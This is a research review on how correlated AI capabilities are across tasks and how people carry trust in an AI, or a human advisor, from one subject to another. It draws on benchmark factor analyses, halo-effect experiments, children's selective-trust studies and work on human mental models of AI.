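*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) called it "largely an open question" whether AI models rank in the same order from one task to the next. Leaderboards now offer a good deal of data on this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to study 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from academic knowledge and scientific coding to imitations of paid professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. In a factor analysis, which looks for hidden abilities that could explain why scores move together, a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

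Other collections of tests give similar results. The research group Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. *AGC-Bench* (2026) compares 83 models in six creative domains and finds that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its scores come from the same leaderboard that Zhu used, so they aren't independent support.

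*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of mental tests. For ten equally correlated tests, that would mean correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56. At face value, then, AI abilities are more closely correlated than human ones, so success in one domain should raise trust in another more when the advisor is an AI.

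There are good reasons to be cautious about this result, one being that the samples mix old models with new ones. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, so a sample containing both will show high correlations even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop included zero. Krakauer split models by period and found that the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 for the next six months and 0.43 after that. The last group contained only four models, so the 0.43 is weak evidence. An earlier analysis by Ryan Kearns, which Zhu describes, adjusted for model size instead of date, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

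The right correlation to use depends on what a person already knows. Someone who has never tried an AI system and doesn't know whether the technology is any good learns something about the whole generation of models from seeing one write working code, so the high correlation across generations is roughly right for them. The programmer already knows she is using one of this year's leading models, so she needs the correlation among current models, which is probably lower.

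Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The post finds some evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in the data. Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better at agentic tasks (working through many steps with tools) than their general level would predict, and worse at vision and advanced maths, which matches where the company was putting its effort. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

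Which explanation is right matters most when deciding how far to trust an assistant in domains that nobody tests. If a single underlying ability explains the scores, ρ between coding and building estimates should be about as high as between any two benchmarks. If the correlation comes from developers working on everything that customers and leaderboards reward, ρ may be much lower for a subject that neither rewards. Tasks with checkable answers are easier to use for both benchmarks and training, so published correlations probably apply better to those tasks than to one like planning a builder's schedule, where many of the facts are missing.

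There is some evidence that models do worse on questions that depend on the details of a particular case. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the hardest activities combined this kind of reasoning with open-ended advice. Scores averaged 70.9% on identifying business opportunities but reached the ceiling on well-defined explanation and mathematical analysis. An assistant may therefore be strong in one part of a subject and weak in another. For example, it could be excellent on building regulations but poor at estimating how long a particular team of builders will take.

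### Strong models with weak spots

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, among the recent advances of language models. The formalization is written in the proof-checking language Lean and dates from November 2026. The paper's own exam, from the same month, asks very different questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

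The exam has 544 such questions, in 136 families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on it. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. People who were given one question per family and only pen and paper got 91%, so the leading models aren't worse than people here on average. But they are less dependable than you would expect from those scores. When a family counted only if the model was right on four tries at each of the four variants, the top five averaged 85.8%.

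A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right and purely random errors would meet the standard of 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster: they nearly always get some questions right and get a few wrong every time. Across the 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. A user could have a long, almost perfect record with such a system without ever having asked one of these questions. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so errors should be rarer in ordinary use.

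Errors of visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers on the exam. By the sixteen-answer standard, the 18 models average 81% on maths and algorithms and 54% on vision. But the rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.9 across all 18 models and about 0.7 among the top nine. A higher maths score is therefore strong evidence that a model is better at vision than other models, but not that it is as good at vision as it is at maths. In the formula, the gap between maths and vision is reflected in μ_B, not ρ.

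Individual models also depart from the pattern. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 93.3% on maths and algorithms, but 47.9% and 67.9% respectively on vision. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a user who had seen only a model's maths results could misjudge its vision performance by a fair amount.

Other tests also find that AI systems share strengths and weaknesses, and that some of the weaknesses are severe. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports that systems differ in overall level but have broadly the same strengths, including language, and weaknesses, including planning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) used visual tasks on which people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, a very strong coder, scored 3.5%. When every model tested scores this low in one domain, success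 in another can justify only slightly more trust, even if performance in the two is perfectly correlated.

So a person needs a decent idea of how good AI systems generally are at B, and their intuition about which tasks are difficult may not give them one. Across the question types in Humanity's First Exam, people's accuracy was negatively correlated with the models' (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well at counting objects, where the models were weak.

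The round numbers at the start set the average assistant's coding accuracy too low, which exaggerated how far the programmer's assistant stood above the rest. Suppose instead that current assistants average 90% on her kind of coding question, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 60% on yes-or-no building questions, with a standard deviation of 10. Her assistant is right about code 95% of the time, one standard deviation above average. If ρ is 0.5, she should expect it to be right about building 65% of the time. That is 5 points more than she should expect from an assistant she knew nothing about, but less than the 70% she manages alone. Even if the correlation were perfect, she should expect only 70%.

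## Do people carry trust in a human advisor from one subject to another?

An impression of one quality in a person can affect how people judge that person's other qualities. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, named this the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one rater who judged 137 aviation cadets. The correlations between the rater's scores for different qualities ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

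A correlation like that doesn't prove bias, because good qualities may really go together. To demonstrate a halo, an experimenter has to hold a quality fixed and change only the general impression. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) did this in *The Halo Effect* with a Belgian college instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. They filmed him in two seven-minute interviews, warm and respectful of his students in one, cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 psychology students watched one interview. On an eight-point scale, their average liking for him was 5.5 after the warm interview and 3.2 after the cold one.

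Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and to very few of the second. Another 34 students, who watched without sound, rated his looks almost the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from what the other students heard.

Most of the students denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. If people are this bad at telling what influenced their judgments, asking the programmer whether a year of good code has affected her view of the assistant's building advice may not get a useful answer.

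Nisbett and Wilson measured appeal, though, not competence. A vet who is good with dogs might come to seem kinder or better at mending cars. People call both effects a halo, but only the second directly changes how good her advice on cars seems. The first could still matter indirectly if people overrate the skills of someone they find appealing. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay more highly when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor.

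### What children conclude from an expert

Developmental psychologists have tested whether trust spreads from one kind of knowledge to another in children as young as three. In the usual experiment, one speaker names familiar objects correctly and another gets them wrong, such as by calling a shoe a duck. Both speakers then give made-up names to an object the child has never seen. By age three or four, children tend to accept the name from the speaker who was right before.

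Koenig and Jaswal (2011), in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, tested whether children's preference for an expert in one subject carries over to another. They told 32 three- and four-year-olds that one of two women was an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone. On video, she identified dogs by breed, while the other woman said only things like "That's a brown dog." The children then chose whom to ask, and whose answer to believe, about either new dogs or unfamiliar man-made objects. Those who could remember which woman was the expert chose her 64% of the time for dogs and 44% of the time for objects, where chance was 50%.

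In a second study, with 32 other children, one woman knew very little about dogs and called each of them a cat. The other made only neutral remarks ("That's a nice one"). This time the children preferred the neutral woman for dogs (65%) and for objects (67%). Koenig and Jaswal conclude that children of this age don't carry trust in an expert over to other subjects, but do carry over distrust of someone incompetent, a "pitchfork effect".

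These studies are small, with 12 to 14 children in each analysis. The 95% interval around that 44% runs from roughly 31% to 57%, so the analysis could have missed a slight halo effect. The pitchfork effect could also be children generalising within a single subject. Both tests were about names, and a woman who calls a dog a cat seems to have trouble with words, not just with dogs, so it would be reasonable to doubt her names for other things.

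Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) provide evidence for that explanation in *The good, the strong, and the accurate*. They showed puppets to 60 children aged three to five, half of whom saw one puppet name four objects correctly and another get all four wrong. These children expected the accurate puppet to be better at naming new objects, but not at knowing what animals eat, lifting things, throwing basketballs or sharing cookies. They also judged the accurate puppet to be smarter, but not nicer. The inaccurate puppet's mistakes were at least as obvious as those of the woman who called dogs cats, yet the children did not expect that puppet to know less about what animals eat.

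The other half saw one puppet lift boxes and baskets that another couldn't. These children expected the strong puppet to be better at all five things, including sharing. On a stricter test applied to each child, 67% generalised that broadly, compared with 22% of those who had seen the naming. So children of this age do form halos, but less readily from accuracy than from physical strength. Part of the reason may be that any English speaker can name a car or a shoe, so the accurate puppet had done no better than average. But this doesn't explain why the children judged the inaccurate puppet so leniently.

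Children seem to infer more from a speaker's accuracy at about age five. Fusaro and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Brosseau-Liard and Birch in which some four-year-olds expected an accurate speaker to know more words, but not to know more facts, have more talents or behave better. Five-year-olds did expect her to know more facts. According to *Selectivity in early prosocial behavior*, a review of research on young children's helping and sharing, five-year-olds also think an accurate speaker is more likely to share her toys. Children may therefore begin to treat accuracy as a sign of broader competence and of niceness at around the same age.

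Children don't always rely on a speaker's record. In an experiment by Brosseau-Liard and Birch, two speakers disagreed about what was in a box. Four- and five-year-olds believed whichever speaker had looked inside, regardless of who had been better at naming things.

### Which subjects seem to belong together

Children also expect certain kinds of knowledge to go together. Koenig and Jaswal describe work by Lutz and Keil (2002) in which three-year-olds knew to ask a doctor rather than a car mechanic about runny noses, and the mechanic about flat tyres. Slightly older children also thought the doctor more likely to know why plants need sunlight, and the mechanic more likely to know how a yo-yo works. The older children were grouping questions by the principles behind them, which fits Goldman's argument about shared information and methods.

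Sobel and Corriveau (2010) found a similar pattern with four-year-olds. One speaker knew what was hidden inside unfamiliar objects but not what was on the back, and another knew the reverse. When the children wanted to know what an object was called, they preferred the speaker who knew about the insides. Children of this age tend to think that a thing's insides determine what kind of thing it is.

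Koenig and Jaswal suspect that in earlier experiments of this kind, children were avoiding the speaker who had been wrong or ignorant rather than seeking out the one who had been right. Hermes et al. (2018) interpret the evidence the same way. That may explain many of the results, but a general distrust of ignorant speakers can't explain Sobel and Corriveau's, because each of their speakers was ignorant about something.

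By contrast, a 1994 study by Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett suggests that young children do extend a person's expertise to unrelated subjects. Four-year-olds who heard about a child whom everyone called an "animal expert" tended to say that he would know how a carburettor works, but that they and an ordinary classmate would not. Koenig and Jaswal note that this finding rested on a single yes-or-no question, and suggest that "animal expert" may sound broader than "dog expert".

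Another difference is that the children in Taylor's study considered only one expert, whereas those in Koenig and Jaswal's had to choose between two people. Having to choose may make children think that knowing about dogs is no reason to trust one person over the other about tools. The programmer's situation is closer to that of the children in Taylor's study, because she has only one assistant open and isn't choosing between two.

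### Political agreement and skill at sorting shapes

An irrelevant impression can affect which advisor adults choose, even when they have seen how accurate each advisor is. In two experiments in *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), Americans recruited online sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule distinguished the two, so people could only guess. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics.

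After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four "sources", whom they believed to be earlier participants but who were really algorithms. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%. Participants saw 20 shape answers and 20 political answers from every source, and found out whether each shape answer was right.

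Participants who could say which sources were more similar to them went on to sort 120 more shapes without feedback. For each shape, they chose which of two sources to hear from and could then change their answer. They expected a bonus for good performance, so they had a reason to choose the source that was better at sorting shapes.

| Source | Chosen (exp. 1 / exp. 2) | Rated competence at shapes, 0–100 | Participant switched after a disagreement |
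|---|---|---|---|
| Politically similar, 80% right on shapes | 33% / 33% | 75 / 72 | 62% / 58% |
| Politically similar, 50% right | 30% / 27% | 69 / 67 | 57% / 45% |
| Politically dissimilar, 80% right | 24% / 23% | 63 / 62 | 58% / 52% |
| Politically dissimilar, 50% right | 13% / 18% | 56 / 58 | 42% / 41% |

People thought the politically similar sources were better at shapes. In both experiments they rated the similar source who was right half the time above the dissimilar one who was right 80% of the time. They also chose to hear from that similar source more often, though the difference was statistically reliable only in the first experiment.

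Averaged across the four sources, political similarity raised competence ratings by about 12 points in the first experiment and 9 in the second, while actual accuracy raised them by about 6 and 4. If the sources had stayed as accurate as before, the advice people chose to hear would have been right about 67% of the time. Choosing the more accurate source whenever one was more accurate would have raised that to 75%, and choosing between sources at random would have given 65%.

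Political similarity mattered less once people had heard an advisor's answer. In the first experiment, the advisor's accuracy affected how often people switched their answers about as much as political similarity did. In the second, it had more than twice as much effect. Marks and colleagues calculate that differences in how competent people thought the advisors were explain all of the effect of politics on switching, but only part of its effect on whom people chose to hear from. Some people may simply have preferred to hear from someone who shared their politics.

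It would hardly have been reasonable to expect allies to be this much better at sorting shapes. If people gave their first impressions as much weight as 8.3 earlier answers, the figure used in the previous section, then 20 checked answers should have shrunk any initial gap to 29% of its size. If we treat the ratings as expected accuracy, which is a stretch, people would have had to start out believing that their allies were more than 30 points better at the task to give these ratings.

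The comparison between politics and accuracy isn't quite fair. The sources differed by 60 points in political agreement but only 30 in accuracy, so the political differences were easier to notice. Marks and colleagues also let people continue only if they had learned who was similar to them, but didn't require them to have learned who was accurate. That left 97 of 154 people in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. Some of them may have had only a vague idea of who was good at shapes and relied on their general impression instead. Nisbett and Wilson consider that a weaker kind of halo effect than one that overrides a judgment people already have good grounds to make.

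It is also unclear what participants carried over from politics. Marks and colleagues suggest that people's warm feelings about an ally affect their view of the ally's other qualities, or that people rely too broadly on the rule of thumb that like-minded people are worth consulting. But the political statements were claims about cause and effect, so participants would have thought a source who agreed with them was right. They may therefore have been carrying over an apparent record of good judgment. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the sources had no real record of accuracy on politics, only one of agreement.

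The study therefore doesn't show that proven skill in one subject raises trust in another. A variation could test this by replacing the political statements with a second task that has checkable answers, and having some sources do well on both tasks, some on one and some on neither. The closest evidence in the existing data is that a source's accuracy on the shape task slightly affected how similar people felt the source was to them. The accurate source's similarity rating was about 4 points higher among politically similar sources, but accuracy made no reliable difference among dissimilar ones.

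### Experts outside their own field

Experts can also misjudge how far their own skill extends. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne writes about experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which medical trials did not support. Ballantyne thinks recognising how common such trespassing is should make experts more modest.

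Some skills seem to transfer between subjects. A chemist knows things that bear on medicine, and many questions don't belong to a single field. That is a reason to give Pauling's views on vitamins more weight than a random stranger's, but not more than those of the doctors who ran the trials.

### Where machines differ

People are used to specialists. A vet has spent years learning about animals instead of engines, so a child has good reason to trust her about dogs but not about tools. Limiting trust by subject in this way may mislead people about AI systems, because AI abilities seem to be more closely correlated than human ones.

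People also have a rough idea of where a human expert's knowledge ends. In Koenig and Jaswal's study, children heard that the dog expert worked with dogs all day at an animal hospital, which explained her skill and also suggested its limits. The programmer has no such information about her assistant, which answers questions about plaster in the same window, and in much the same confident prose, as questions about code.

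If a machine's pleasant manner creates a halo effect, as the Belgian instructor's did, people would trust the machine more both on subjects it handles well and on those it handles badly. But Nisbett and Wilson's students were judging a man, and the participants in Marks and colleagues' experiments thought the algorithms were people, so we can't assume either result holds for an advisor that people know is a machine.

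## Do people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others?

People who know they are judging a machine seem to expect its abilities to be more alike than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, where people took a trivia quiz and guessed how a partner had done on the same questions. Half had a human partner and half an "AI system". Nobody took advice from their partner, so the study measured beliefs about the partner, not reliance on it.

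In a January 2023 study, 203 American online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 questions over four rounds. Each round had one set on each of four topics: art history, video games, cities and maths. After every set, participants guessed their own score and their partner's, and better guesses about the partner earned a bonus of up to $2. Two thirds of the participants then saw both true scores, and the rest never did.

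The human partners were the five best and five worst scorers among 34 people who had taken the quiz earlier. To match them, Kelly and colleagues ran six language-model set-ups on the quiz and, for each topic, chose one that scored about as well as the best scorers and one that scored about as badly as the worst.

| Topic | Strong person | Strong AI | Weak person | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art history | 75% | 77% | 30% | 29% |
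| Video games | 74% | 73% | 51% | 52% |
| Cities | 71% | 71% | 34% | 31% |
| Maths | 90% | 90% | 60% | 63% |

Participants who never saw the true scores thought an AI partner got 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and that a human partner got 0.8 more right. Feedback shrank this difference, but after 16 sets people still rated the strong AI about 0.6 points above the equally strong person.

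### Measuring what people think a partner can do

To find out whether participants had one opinion of their partner or several, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates how able someone is from how hard the test is. In a simple version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability a and difficulty d:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - d)}}$$

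Someone with an ability (a) of 1 should get about 9 out of 12 on a set with a difficulty (d) of 0, 6 if the difficulty is 1, and 3 if it is 2. Testers normally estimate a and d from real scores, but Kelly and colleagues estimated them from participants' guesses. Here, a is how able a participant thought the partner was, and d is how hard the participant thought the set was for that partner.

They then compared a version that gave each partner a single perceived ability with one that gave each partner four, one per topic. The four-ability version better predicted participants' guesses in the last four sets, for both AI and human partners. For AI partners, it put an average probability of about 18% on the exact score a participant guessed, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for picking a score at random. So people did form separate opinions of an AI's ability in each topic,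 but allowing for them improved the predictions only a little.

Participants' ratings of an AI on different topics were closely correlated, so those who rated it highly on art history, for example, also tended to rate it highly on cities. These correlations were significantly higher for AI partners than for human partners, even though participants in this comparison had all seen the true scores, which were about as closely correlated for the AI systems as for the people. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

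The clearest sign that people generalise from one topic to another comes from those who had the weak AI. In the first round, they expected it to score about the same on art history, video games and cities, and they underestimated it on video games and maths. After that round, they lowered their guesses by about the same amount on all four topics, including video games and maths, where their guesses were already too low. The AI's bad scores on art history and cities seem to have lowered people's expectations of it on the topics it was better at.

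By the last round, participants had seen true scores for 36 questions in each topic. If an initial opinion counts as much as 8.3 earlier answers, the figure used in earlier sections, it should have made up less than a fifth of the estimate. But participants' guesses for the AI were still bunched around its overall average, too high in its worst topics and too low in its best. Forgetting probably explains some of this, since participants were answering 192 questions of their own with little money at stake. But forgetting would also affect guesses about people, and those were less bunched.

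### Was it a mistake?

The strong AI's four scores came from four different set-ups, so participants who expected them to correlate, as one system's scores might, were judging a system that didn't exist. On public leaderboards, AI abilities correlate more strongly than human ones, so it isn't a bias to start with that expectation, but it was a mistake to keep it after seeing the scores.

Closely correlated abilities can still be uneven, as with maths and vision. *Do Great Minds Think Alike?* compares trivia players with question-answering systems and finds that the people were more consistent across areas of skill than most of the systems.

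People may expect less variation from an AI because they don't use themselves as a guide to it. When participants without feedback thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their guess for a human partner too, but their guess for an AI stayed about the same. Among participants who got feedback, their view of their own ability helped predict their guesses about people but not their guesses about AI. Someone who finds art history harder than geography therefore has a rough idea of where another person will struggle, but no similar guide for an AI.

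Kumar (2024), in *Human Mental Models of Self, Others, and AI Agents*, argues from related experiments that people continue to relate their own ability to someone else's in a simple way when the task is simple and they have seen little data. How quickly that relationship becomes more complex is an open question. The programmer has observed her assistant for a year, but almost entirely on code.

### What a single answer changes

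Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much smaller step, from one answer to one other question. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The change in belief is

$$\Delta = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

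where b(x | f) is the prior belief that model f will get question x right, and b(x | x′, f) is the posterior belief after seeing its answer to question x′. Vafa and colleagues call the posterior belief the output of the "human generalization function", a rule that takes what people have seen a model do and returns what they expect of it elsewhere.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections of tests for language models, and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles and film recommendations. When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, most pairs produced no change in belief. To learn more from each participant, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick pairs likely to change people's minds, and from then on used mostly those pairs. The 18,972 judgments they collected therefore include many more changes in belief than random pairs would have produced.

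Even for random pairs, BERT predicted an average 32% chance of a change when the model's first answer was right and 46% when it was wrong. These figures may be too high, because BERT was trained on data that the researchers had deliberately filled with changes.

BERT could also predict fairly well which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time. Using only whether the first answer was right gives 60%, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raises this to 69%. So people do respond to subject boundaries, but the wording of the questions helps predict a good deal more of their response. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change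 beliefs about arithmetic.

One participant reasoned, "This question is just math, it should know." Another assumed the model would do badly on a question because, like the one before, it could be answered by searching online. Both were grouping questions by how they imagined a computer would answer them. By that logic, the programmer might see code and building schedules as closely related if she thinks of both as calculation, but as unrelated if she thinks scheduling depends on knowing the builders.

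### How a better model can serve its user worse

A model's usefulness depends on which questions people bring to it as well as on how many it can answer. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that get every arithmetic question right. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

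Suppose a user has 100 questions, 50 on arithmetic, 25 on easier calculus and 25 on harder calculus. She tries the weaker model, sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it just those 50 questions, which it answers correctly. She then tries the stronger model, sees it handle arithmetic and the harder calculus, and reasonably concludes that it can do maths. She gives it all 100 questions. It gets the 25 easier calculus questions wrong, and she has no reason to doubt those answers. The stronger model is at least as good on every question, but her error rate is 25% with it and zero with the weaker model.

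Whether she is worse off depends on how much a mistake harms her, because the stronger model also gave her 25 more right answers. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts c points, she scores 50 with the weaker model and 75 − 25c with the stronger one. The scores are equal when c is 1. When c is 3, she scores 0 with the stronger model and still scores 50 with the weaker one.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for almost any two models. A user could happen to ask the better model only questions it gets wrong and the worse model only questions it gets right, as long as such questions exist. The proof doesn't show how often real users do anything like this.

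To estimate that, they compared eight language models' actual answers with BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing one earlier answer. They scored how well the two matched, giving wrong answers more weight to represent more cautious users. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, someone should use a model only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 99% when c is 99.

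OpenAI's GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at 50%, scoring 0.569 compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, but at 99% it came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can have false confidence in larger models when mistakes would be serious.

That last difference is small, and the score exaggerates its importance. At a 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The simulated users were a little over 60% confident in those answers whichever model gave them, and only a percentage point or two more confident in GPT-4's than in Alpaca's. Making fewer mistakes also hardly improves GPT-4's score. So the arithmetic and calculus example shows a real danger, but the data are weak evidence that GPT-4's users were worse off.

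### Wrong for machines, better for people

All eight models are now several generations old, and their particular failures are out of date. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question about how much people save from extra income, then failed at simple arithmetic. It also answered correctly that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy, but got wrong a question about whether stabbing someone is more clearly wrong than taking away a child's games. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

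In a small follow-up, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from language models with answers from 15 people, on school chemistry and logic puzzles, without telling participants which were which. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. Since participants didn't know whether they were judging a person or a model, the difference must lie in the answers, with people's answers fitting the participants' inferences better than the models' did.

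Researchers can make this mistake too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns those who use language models to simulate people that a model may correctly define a concept such as metaphor and then fail to recognise examples that anyone who understood the definition would easily spot. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. If that happens often, even people who only generalise between similar questions will sometimes trust a model too much.

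*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment about choices rather than abilities, also found that people's average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people than for AI. But participants projected their own choices onto AI about 87% as strongly as onto other people. This difference is smaller than one would expect from the trivia quiz, where people's view of themselves had much less to do with what they expected of an AI. Perhaps people think an AI knows more than they do but would want roughly the same things.

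### Strong correlations and small updates

People think an AI's abilities are closely correlated, yet seeing its answer to one question usually doesn't change how they expect it to do on another, partly because one answer is very little evidence. Suppose someone expects 70% accuracy in two domains, holds that view as firmly as if it came from 8.3 answers, and believes the correlation between the domains is 0.8. One right answer in the first domain should raise her expectation in the second by less than 3 percentage points, a change many people wouldn't bother to make. Twelve right answers in a row, a full set in the trivia quiz, should raise it by 14 points.

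The two studies also treat people's general opinion of AI differently. Enthusiasts will give an AI high marks on every topic and sceptics will give it low ones, so marks on different topics will correlate across participants even if nobody has generalised from what they saw. Vafa and colleagues subtract each person's prior belief, which removes general opinion from their measure. General opinion can't fully explain the quiz results either, because participants lowered their guesses on all four topics after seeing the weak AI's scores.

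The choice of topics probably matters as well. People first expected similar scores on art history, video games and cities, which may look like one domain to someone who thinks of an AI as a machine for looking up facts. The 79 tasks were much more varied.

Earlier studies of robots also suggest that people combine a general opinion with what they learn from particular tasks. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people who watched a robot succeed or fail at a task changed their trust in it most for tasks of the same type. Their general trust in the robot was correlated with their trust in it for particular tasks, but didn't capture how much that trust varied between tasks. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) reports that 200 people who played with a simulated robot carried their estimate of its capability over to one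 later task slightly better than to another.

If this account is right, the programmer's trust in her assistant's building advice won't jump when it fixes one more bug. But a year of fixed bugs could still raise her trust a lot, in steps mostly too small for her to notice. Vafa and colleagues didn't test this gradual change, because their participants saw only one answer at a time.

Later work has extended these two studies more than it has repeated them. In a study led by Mark Steyvers, who also worked on the trivia quiz, people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers (UC Irvine, 2025). This supports the quiz's finding about optimism, but not its finding about correlation. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what users think an AI can do, but within translation rather than across unrelated subjects. The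 quiz took place about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had much experience with a general-purpose assistant, so its correlations may not describe today's users. However, Biswas and colleagues still found some generalising in 2026.

### Does an assistant that does more things seem more intelligent?

A user may also form a general opinion of an assistant from the range of things it offers to do, before seeing how well it does any of them. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, a July 2026 study of 270 American Reddit users. Each saw a post about COVID-19 vaccines beside an AI assistant's panel. For some, the panel only summarised the post. For others, it also labelled the topic and checked the facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

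The people who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They also rated it as more intelligent, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and this difference wasn't statistically reliable after Mao and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Trust in the assistant's ability didn't reliably change either, and the explanation made almost no difference to perceived intelligence. The extra functions could still have a moderate effect on perceived intelligence, since the results are compatible with anything from about zero to half a standard deviation.

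Across all participants, those who thought the assistant was more versatile also tended to think it was more intelligent, a strong association (0.595, where 1 would be perfect). If this were entirely because perceived versatility made the assistant seem more intelligent, the extra functions should have raised perceived intelligence by nearly half a standard deviation. That is about twice the increase Mao and colleagues observed, though just within the margin of error. But a halo effect could also produce the association without either belief causing the other.

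The extra functions affected versatility ratings more among people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge. Mao and colleagues found this by searching for such differences, so it needs confirming in a new sample.

Describing an AI directly may affect what people expect of it more than listing its functions does. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion version believed more strongly that language models have capacities such as intentions and memory, and a second experiment with 604 people gave the same result. Neither experiment gave people a track record to judge. Mao and colleagues' participants saw one set of outputs on one post and had little chance to test the assistant,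 whereas the programmer has been running her assistant's code for a year.

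## Which AI successes and failures do people read too much into?

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for people's assumption that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. If people assume this, they will read too much into an AI's successes on tasks that humans find hard and its failures on tasks that humans find easy. For example, someone who sees an AI assistant write good code may conclude that it can also estimate how long a small job will take, because most people find that easier than programming.

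### What one answer seems to reveal

Dreyfuss and Raux start from how people judge one another in a subject such as maths. They assume that people credit everyone with a single level of ability. Abler people do better on every problem, and everyone does worse on harder problems. A success is then stronger evidence of high ability if the problem was hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability if the problem was easy. People who project apply this ability model to an AI, but judge a problem's difficulty for the AI by its difficulty for humans:

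$$\text{perceived AI difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{human difficulty} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{true AI difficulty}$$

When λ is 0, a person correctly judges which tasks are hard for the AI, and when λ is 1, she judges this entirely by which tasks are hard for people.

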